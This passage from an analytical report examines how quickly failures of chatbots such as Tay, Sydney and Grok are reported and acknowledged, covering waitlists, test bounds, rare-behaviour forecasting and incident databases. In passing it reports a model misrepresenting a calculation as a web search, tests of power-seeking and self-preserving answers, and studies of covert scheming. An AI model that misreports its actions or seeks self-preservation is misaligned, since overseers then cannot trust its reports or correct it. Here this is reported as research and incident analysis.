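A developer can also admit people steadily. If it adds g people a day, starting from none, it can expect g·c·p·r·t²/2 reports by day t, and the first arrives after √(π/(2·g·c·p·r)) days on average. At a pace that reaches a million people in 15 days, the first report arrives after an average of 2.4 days, when about 160,000 people have access. Around 50 failures have happened by then, as before. If the developer keeps admitting people while it works on the fix, about 157 more failures happen during the three-day response. If it stops admitting people when the report arrives, about 97 more happen. Stopping is easy with a waitlist because the developer doesn't have to take the product away from anyone.

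The people in a trial may also differ from later users. The table shows what happens with 10,000 testers if they report failures more often, or run into them less often, than the users in the example.

| Testers | p | r | Mean time to first report | Failures up to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the later users | 1/10,000 | 1/50 | 25 days | 50 |
| Quicker to report | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 5 days | 10 |
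| Less likely to meet the failure | 1/100,000 | 1/50 | 250 days | 50 |
| Both | 1/100,000 | 1/10 | 50 days | 10 |

With these numbers, enthusiasts' frequent reports don't make up for their politeness to the chatbot. If testers never do what triggers a failure, as may have happened in Microsoft's user studies for Tay, the trial won't reveal it, however long it runs.

The share r should also count only reports that reach someone able to act on them. Deepa Gupta complained during Microsoft's Indian test of Sydney, but as far as anyone has shown, no report reached such a person, so r was zero. A larger test would have produced more complaints, and perhaps one that someone understood, but Microsoft could have gained as much by reading Gupta's.

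### Who was waiting for Bing, and who could use it

Microsoft explained its waitlist in *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety work on the chatbot. The company wanted to limit the number of people in the preview so it could learn how they used and misused the product before a broader release. It also required users to sign in with a Microsoft account, to discourage abuse and to let it act against people who broke its rules.

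Several large numbers circulated in those weeks, and only one of them describes people who had been let in.

| Date (2023) | Figure | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | More than 1 million | People who had joined the waitlist |
| 15 February | "Multiple millions" | People on the waitlist |
| 22 February | More than 1 million | People admitted to the preview |
| 4 May | No limit | Anyone with a Microsoft account |

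Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, announced the first figure 48 hours after sign-ups opened. Endicott pointed out in *New Bing powered by ChatGPT gets over 1 million signups* that many of the people who had signed up did not have access yet. BetaNews' *Microsoft shares an update about the waitlist for the new Bing* reproduces Mehdi's 15 February post, in which he wrote that the company was "slowly scaling people off the waitlist daily". The figure for people admitted comes from Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

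Microsoft ended the Bing waitlist gradually. Okemwa (2023), in *Try your luck and sign up for the new Bing*, reported on 16 March that some people were getting access as soon as they signed up, although Microsoft said it had not scrapped the list. On 4 May Microsoft announced an open preview and dropped the list.

People on the waitlist could read screenshots of Sydney's threats but could not yet talk to it themselves. Microsoft has not said how many people it had admitted by 17 February, when it capped the length of conversations. If it admitted them at a steady pace from 7 to 22 February, the number was about 670,000. The actual number was probably lower, since Mehdi was still describing the pace as slow on the 15th.

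The number of conversations is harder to estimate. Engadget's *Microsoft says Bing has crossed 100 million daily active users* reports over 45 million chats in about the first month, with an average of three per session. A "chat" here must mean something like one question and its answer, since a session contains several. That makes about 15 million conversations, or half a million a day. Dividing by a million people gives a c of about 0.5, a quarter of the value in the example.

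With steady admissions and that value of c, users had about 1.7 million conversations before the caps. By Microsoft's figure, about 1% of these, or roughly 17,000, had 50 or more messages. If one in a hundred of those long conversations turned hostile, there were about 170 hostile conversations, and p was 1/10,000, as in the example. Nobody outside Microsoft knows the real share, and this estimate leaves out threats in short conversations such as Marvin von Hagen's.

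The first widely shared complaint, about the *Avatar* argument, came on the fifth day, after about 420,000 conversations under the same assumptions. At face value, that puts p·r at roughly 1 in 420,000, close to the 1 in 500,000 in the example. The match is partly luck, because a single report is compatible with a rate almost four times higher or about forty times lower. Someone may also have complained earlier without attracting attention. We can estimate only the product p·r from the date of a first report, not p or r separately, since a rare failure that everyone reports would produce the same date as a common one that hardly anyone reports.

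Mehdi wrote that Microsoft gave priority to people who used Bing and Microsoft Edge by default and had installed the Bing app. These people may have been more forgiving than the general public. But Microsoft also published instructions for moving up the list by changing these settings, so anyone eager to test the chatbot's limits could get in sooner. It's hard to tell whether the priority rule raised or lowered the chance of finding the chatbot's hostility early.

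The benefit of the waitlist is clearer. Microsoft counted more than half a billion chats in the first 90 days, so the average rose from 1.5 million a day in the first month to about 7.6 million a day over the next two. If Microsoft had first encountered the hostility in April and taken as long to respond, about five times as many chats would have taken place in the meantime. Thurrott (2023) made the same point informally in February, describing the chatbot's odd replies as the reason for having a limited preview.

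### Private chats and public replies

When Sydney insulted someone, that person was usually the only one who saw it. Tay and the @grok account posted their replies publicly, so more people were exposed to a failure and more people could report it.

Suppose the user reports a failure one time in 50 and each reader one time in 1,000. The median Grok reply on X gets 44 impressions, so assume 44 readers. The chance that at least one person reports a given failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999⁴⁴, or about 6%, three times the 2% chance in a private chat. The first report, which starts the report-to-acknowledgment lag, then comes after about 16 failures instead of 50, and in a third of the time. But 45 people see each failure, so about 720 people have seen one by then, compared with 50 in private chats.

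A median also understates the audience for the worst posts. People share offensive replies because they are offensive, so a few reach far more than 44 readers, and those are the most likely to draw a complaint.

The difference matters most when the user wants the failure. The 4chan users who got Tay to praise Hitler had no reason to complain to Microsoft, and someone who asks Grok to undress a stranger is unlikely to report the result. For such users r is close to zero, so nearly all reports have to come from readers or targets. Zoë Quinn might never have learned of Tay's insult if users had obtained it in a private chat. Grok's separate app and website create this problem, because someone whose photograph is altered there may not find out until the picture appears elsewhere.

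People who are kept off a chatbot by a waitlist can still see what it produces if its users post the results publicly. According to Social Media Today, which cites SpaceX's stock-market filing, X had 550 million users in March 2026 and Grok had about 117 million. Even if all of Grok's users were also on X, nearly four in five X users did not use Grok but could still come across its replies. If xAI had tested image editing with 10,000 chosen users and let them post the results, anyone with a photograph on X could have become a target.

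Public replies can also raise p. Users on 4chan saw what Tay would post and tried to get more of it. Requests for edited images surged after Musk shared his own picture. The simple model assumes that p and c stay the same after the first report, so it probably underestimates how many failures a public chatbot produces while the developer is responding.

### Limiting a feature to subscribers

A developer can also reduce N after a failure becomes known. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image creation on X to paying users. By March, X and xAI had about 6.3 million paying subscribers between them, Social Media Today reports, which is about 5% of the number of Grok users. Grok's own paid plans have 1.9 million subscribers, or 1.6% of its users, according to Fortune (2026), so restricting a feature to them alone would reduce N further.

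Limiting access to subscribers cuts failures by a smaller proportion than it cuts users if subscribers are more active than other people. AI Forensics attributed 22% of Grok's images to verified users. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the limit removed about 95% of users but only 78% of images. On these figures, a subscriber made about five times as many images as another user, though the subscriber count is from March and the image count is from around the turn of the year.

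The limit did not shrink the audience of each image, because everyone on X could still see what subscribers posted. It would also slow the discovery of any new fault, because with 22% of the previous activity, the first report would take about four and a half times as long to arrive. That delay seems acceptable when the known failure is serious, but it means that a period without new reports after a restriction is weak evidence that the product has become safe.

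### What a clean test can rule out

Developers would rather find a failure before release, before any users are exposed. If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%, so a test of n conversations without a failure puts p below about 3/n at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to doctors and surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

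To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. A rate just below that would still produce almost 200 failures a day among a million users who each have two conversations a day. To be confident of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need six million test conversations without a failure.

The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a trial without adverse events to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events. A developer that waits for users to complain hasn't looked thoroughly. The two-week trial with 10,000 people produces 280,000 conversations. If the developer checks them all and finds no failure, p is below about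 1 in 93,000. If it only receives no complaints, the same limit applies to p·r. If r is 1/50, p could be as high as 1 in 1,900, five times the rate in the example.

Even after complaints arrive, their number is a poor guide to how often a failure occurs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that under regulatory guidance, companies should not use the rate of spontaneous reports to classify how common a side effect is. The number of Sydney screenshots on Reddit is a similarly poor measure of how often the chatbot was hostile, because it depends on how many users thought a hostile reply was worth posting.

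The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, and Microsoft says that experts put the Bing chatbot through many more rounds of this testing before the preview. Other testers looked for shortcomings without trying to attack it. Yet Microsoft writes that it learned of the trouble with very long sessions during the preview. Either the testers rarely talked to the chatbot for that long, or they saw hostile replies and did not recognize how often users would get them. By April 2023 Microsoft was also using a program to simulate users in test conversations, with GPT-4 labelling the results. The company could add new kinds of conversation to these tests, but only after somebody had thought of them or encountered them.

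### Forecasting failures that the test has not shown

A test that finds no failures is more informative if the developer measures how close each conversation came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, is based on this idea. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability can be measurable even if the one reply a tester saw was harmless.

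Hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, and the forecast works in much the same way:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log q), which spreads out probabilities close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, predicts roughly a straight line under fairly general conditions.
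4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the planned deployment. For 100,000 queries, this is the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse requests wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast. An underestimate can lead a developer to release something it shouldn't.

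The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, but the typical error was smaller, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. To save computing time, the main tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

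A second experiment is closer to what happened with Grok. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then measured how often each one led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. For individual questions, their forecast of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer could in principle use this method to estimate the chance that a customer's harmless-looking instructions will cause bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a chatbot does in open conversation.

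The method assumes that later users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if the test set lacks some rare kind of input, the forecast will tend to be too low. The 4chan thread about Tay was such an input. A waitlist that favours a company's loyal customers could leave the same gap, no matter how many of them it admits. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using current conversations.

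Later work reduced the number of samples needed to measure these probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take ten to twenty times as many. They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

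Harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer that tests one version of a question learns little about the others. The technique requires access to a model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions. It can't yet estimate how often a long conversation would go wrong, as Kevin Roose's did over two hours.

Two other studies address how to measure such small probabilities and judge estimates of them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method that needs no access to a model's internals to estimate how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied greatly with the assumed mix of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalize underestimates more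 heavily than overestimates and still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct approach used at OpenAI. Researchers removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write another. Automated graders counted unwanted replies in 20 categories to forecast their rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Forecasts were more useful where behaviour changed, and across several releases they correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least a factor of 1.5.

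Even at this scale, the method can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release for new kinds of misbehaviour. The limit would be about 1 in 230,000 under the 3/n rule, but they assumed the audit needed ten examples to recognize a new kind, and they allowed for up to ten kinds at once. To be sure enough of getting ten examples of each, they had to expect twenty, which raised the limit to about 1 in 35,000. For behaviours it already knows how to look for, OpenAI puts the simulation's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At two million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could still happen about ten times a day.

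The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the software that generated the test replies differed from the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Such differences would also have mattered for Grok in July 2025, if xAI is right that the @grok bot's code caused the fault by restoring old instructions. Replaying conversations through the language model alone would not have revealed the fault, but replaying them through the bot's updated software might have done so before release.

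## How reliable the reconstructed lags are

Outsiders worked out most of the times for Tay, Sydney and Grok from records made for other purposes, such as links to posts and update notes in news articles, and the companies supplied the rest. Many of the errors in this evidence make a company seem to have responded faster than it did, because users' complaints are more likely to be lost than official statements.

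### Where the times come from

Links to posts on Twitter, now X, give the most precise times. Each link ends in the post's ID. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds between 01:42:54.657 UTC on 4 November 2010 and the time of posting. This works even for deleted posts, as long as an old article still contains the link. The ID doesn't contain the post's text. It also doesn't show when the failure happened, since a user may share a screenshot hours after taking it.

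When a post is deleted, the time it was posted is usually lost unless someone linked to it. Microsoft deleted many of Tay's offensive tweets and later made the account private, so the earliest offensive tweet may be lost.

Web archives record when they copied each page. A copy proves that a text existed by then, and an earlier copy without the text narrows down when it appeared. The update notes on The Verge's Tay article narrow down the timing of Microsoft's first statement in the same way. But archives miss many pages. Microsoft's support forum has gone offline, as Willison noted, so if someone complained about Sydney there before Deepa Gupta did and no archive copied the thread, the evidence is gone.

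News articles often give their publication time without a time zone, so a lag counted in days can be off by one. When xAI apologized in July 2025, it was Friday in California but already Saturday in New York. The lag from the code change, made on 7 July in California, is four days using Friday's date and five using Saturday's, although at most 97 hours had passed.

When a complaint's date is unknown, the date of an article is sometimes used instead. The first report of Grok's posts about Hillsborough is dated "by 8 March" 2026 because Sky News published its analysis that day, and nobody has published the time of Liverpool's complaint. If the club complained on 6 March, the lag from report to acknowledgment is two days longer than the article dates imply.

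Company post-mortems are often the only source for when a failure began. Only xAI knows whether someone changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 am on 14 May 2025. Outsiders can test such a claim against the chatbot's public replies. If the ID of a reply with the same fault dates it before the stated start, the company's account is wrong or incomplete. xAI's stated start for the July 2025 failure has this problem. Finding no earlier reply is weaker evidence that the account is right, since someone may have deleted one. For private chats like Bing's, outsiders have only what users chose to share.

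### Ranges instead of single times

Statisticians call an event interval-censored when they know only that it happened between two times. If a lag started between *a* and *b* and ended between *c* and *d*, it lasted at least *c* − *b* and at most *d* − *a*.

For Tay, the lag from Microsoft's awareness to its first statement has two uncertain ends (times in EDT):

| Event | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
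| Someone at Microsoft with power to act learns of the failure | Wed, 8:14 am | Thu, 12:20 am |
| Microsoft's first statement | Thu, 6:50 am | Thu, 10:52 am |

The shortest possible lag is 6.5 hours, from 12:20 am to 6:50 am on Thursday. The longest is 26.6 hours, from 8:14 am on Wednesday to 10:52 am on Thursday. The 20.1-hour difference combines 16.1 hours of uncertainty about when the developer became aware of the failure and 4 hours about when it made its statement. Knowing exactly when the developer became aware would therefore remove four-fifths of the uncertainty.

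The midpoint of the range, 16.6 hours, is no better an estimate than any other value in it, but other evidence can narrow the range. Microsoft probably didn't learn of the abuse before the first 4chan thread appeared, at about 2 pm on Wednesday. If so, the lag was at most 20.9 hours.

A date without an hour also leaves the time of an event uncertain by up to 24 hours. The "three days" between the *Avatar* argument on 12 February 2023 and Microsoft's post, probably published on 15 February, could be between 48 and 96 hours. The "one day" between the first dated press coverage and that post could be anywhere from a few minutes to nearly two days.

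Two lags that depend on the same uncertain time can be compared more precisely than their ranges suggest. Tay's lag from release (22.6 to 26.6 hours) and its lag from Zoë Quinn's complaint (9.3 to 13.3 hours) both end with the same Microsoft statement, so they differ by 13 hours and 17 minutes regardless of when Microsoft made it.

If a developer never acknowledges a failure, only a minimum lag can be given. No one has shown that the developer of Grok Lite acknowledged the gibberish it produced in August 2026. Leaving such incidents out of an average makes developers look faster to acknowledge failures than they are. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for times until events such as death or relapse, can include these incidents by recording each lag as longer than the period checked.

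### Earlier complaints can still surface

An early complaint shows that a failure had been reported by that date, but an earlier report may exist. When Gupta's thread resurfaced, for instance, Sydney's lag between report and acknowledgment went from three days to 84.

Users couldn't have complained about Tay before its release, so the first report must have come between 8:14 am and 9:31 pm on 23 March 2016. The lag from that report to the acknowledgment was therefore between 9.3 and 26.6 hours. The shorter range above applies only to Quinn's complaint.

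The reconstructed report-to-acknowledgment lags are more likely to be too short than too long. Missing an early acknowledgment would make a lag too long, but a search seems more likely to miss an early complaint, which would make it too short. Reporters ask companies for statements and quote the answers, but few people have a reason to quote an ordinary user's complaint until the story is famous.

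The error also varies between incidents. Many people went looking for Sydney's history once it was in the news. Nobody does this for a little-known chatbot, so the earliest report found will usually be the one that attracted attention, and its developer will look faster than Microsoft even if it wasn't.

### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors build from contributors' submissions, mostly news articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's main fields, which include one date for each incident and a publication date and submission date for each report attached to it.

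*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in an ongoing episode. If neither is available, they may use, in order of preference, the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, the date of the first public report of harm, or the publication date of the main source. The same field can therefore hold the date of the harm in one record and the date of an article in another. Editors should explain a fallback date in a note, but a researcher who downloads only the dates won't see the note.

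The database can attach responses to an incident, but it defines a response as a concrete action, such as suspending a system or opening an investigation. An apology qualifies as redress. A bare admission that something went wrong doesn't clearly qualify, although it would end the acknowledgment lag. The guide has no separate field for the date of a user's first complaint or the date the developer became aware. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident, its discovery, its publication and the response can be months or years apart.

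The dates of the attached reports don't always show how long it took for an incident to be reported. For example, one of the reports on Tay is a copy of Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020), and using its date would give a delay of about four years.

The OECD's monitor is more automated. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models decide whether the event is an incident and write its title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The monitor collects articles for four days and is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event.

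This window is too short for some of the responses described here. X Safety announced its restrictions on Grok's image editing on 14 January 2026, 12 days after the abuse became major news. Articles about the restrictions would probably have been placed in a different record from the first articles about the abuse.

The OECD record *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* illustrates other problems. Its identifier is dated 23 January 2026, two weeks after the period the record describes. The AI-generated summary places the harm between 29 December and 9 January, almost exactly the period that the nonprofit CCDH sampled, although users had complained earlier. It also describes all three million images as non-consensual, which the CCDH could not have established. According to the summary, restrictions came only after a public outcry, but it gives no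 date for them or for X's first statement.

The OECD wants better incident submissions, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. The 88 included the date of occurrence and the actions people took in response. The OECD also plans to let people submit incidents directly. A submission could then serve as a dated report of a failure even if no newspaper covered it.

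Better forms won't remove all the doubt. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty in incident records is unavoidable.

### Failures that become famous

Tay, Sydney and Grok are in the record because the public noticed them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a database entry:

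1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognizes it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply across filters, so if half of all harms passed each one, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues' example of an incident with a high chance of inclusion is an American chatbot that produces something shocking, goes viral and draws a public statement from its developer. Nearly every case covered here fits that description. The example also means that an acknowledgment itself makes an incident easier to find.

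By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, and most of those who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read. The database also deliberately excludes many chatbot failures. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an offensive reply is not automatically an incident, and errors that stay inside private testing usually don't count. A failure that a developer catches and corrects before anyone outside complains will rarely appear in the database.

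Driverless cars are one of the few cases where press-based records can be compared with a fuller count, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the two from January 2019 to February 2025. The AI Incident Database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the database recorded more incidents because news coverage had increased.

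Tay, Sydney and Grok are famous cases, which could bias the lags in either direction. A failure that a developer fixes within an hour has little time to become news, so famous cases may overrepresent slow responses. But journalists press companies for answers about famous failures, while the developer of an obscure chatbot may never say anything, so famous cases may also overrepresent quick acknowledgments.

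Five of the famous cases have a figure for the acknowledgment lag, but averaging them doesn't show how long developers usually take, since all five come from two companies and were included because the failures became notorious. The lags are about 1 day for Tay, 8 days for Sydney, 1.6 and 0.7 days for Grok's text failures of May and July 2025, and 10 days for its image editing. Their mean is 4.3 days and their median is 1.6. If the image-editing lag starts with 404 Media's article of 6 May 2025, the mean rises to about 51 days, while the median doesn't change.

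### Studies of delay across many incidents

Two studies from 2026 measured delays in larger collections. Neither timed acknowledgments.

| Study | Sample | Delay measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Incidents with both dates, from 9,001 in three databases | Start of the harm to the database's date | Median 117 days; middle half 5 to 485 days |
| *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* | 75 driverless-car incidents with 565 reports, 2014 to 2025 | Incident to report | Mean 170 days |
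| The same | Deepfake incidents after 2021, from 296 with 1,114 reports since 2017 | Incident to report | Median 1 day |

The 117-day figure does not show how long the public took to notice a typical failure, because the sample includes long-running harms, such as discriminatory decisions, which may continue for years before anyone records them. When the records gave only a month or year for the start of a harm, the researchers used the first day of that period. A harm recorded only as starting in 2024 would count from 1 January, which could add almost a year to the measured delay. This was reasonable for comparing incidents with companies' financial filings, but a study of delay would need to keep the whole range of possible start dates.

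The figure for driverless cars depends heavily on a few very long delays. The curve the researchers fitted to the data implies a median of about 17 days, a tenth of the mean. They appear to have measured the delay for every report, including articles written long after the event. They also discarded delays that were negative or longer than five years, typically 8% to 13% of records. Many negative delays must be errors, but some may be real. Gupta, for example, complained 76 days before the launch that made Sydney famous.

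The one-day median for deepfakes is closer to the pace of chatbot scandals, perhaps because both spread on social media. But that median measures how long articles took to appear, and a newspaper can report a failure long before the developer admits it. Database entries can come later still. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of covert misbehaviour by AI systems, notes that a report can take days, weeks or months to be added.

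Company disclosures fill few of these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to American securities regulators and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there.

### Records that would remove most of the error

Developers could settle most of these dates with records that many of them probably keep already:

- **Change logs** that show when each model, system prompt or piece of surrounding code reached users, and how many users received it.
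- **Complaint logs** that show when each complaint arrived, when an employee first read it, and when it reached someone who could act.
- **Failure counts** for each hour before and after a fix, including replies that an automatic filter deleted.

The change log would supply the missing release time for Grok's failure of February 2025 and show whether any update preceded the racist posts of March 2026. It would also identify the model that answered Gupta, which would settle whether to measure Sydney's lag from its use in India or from the February launch. The complaint log would show any earlier reports that never became public, and when Microsoft learned of Tay's behaviour. Failure counts would be most useful for dating fixes, for example by showing what effect Bing's turn caps had.

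These logs would still come from the company at fault, but they are harder for it to slant than an explanation written after a scandal, because software records events automatically as they happen and an outside auditor can check the entries against public posts. The logs would have to cover the live product, which xAI's published prompts did not do in July 2025.

Reporting laws may produce better records without making them public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the incident reports they receive. California's rules for driverless test cars go further by requiring companies to report both their collisions and the miles they drive, which let researchers calculate a collision rate and find that press coverage tracked it poorly. Chatbot developers have no equivalent duty to publish their failures and the number of conversations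 in which those failures occurred.
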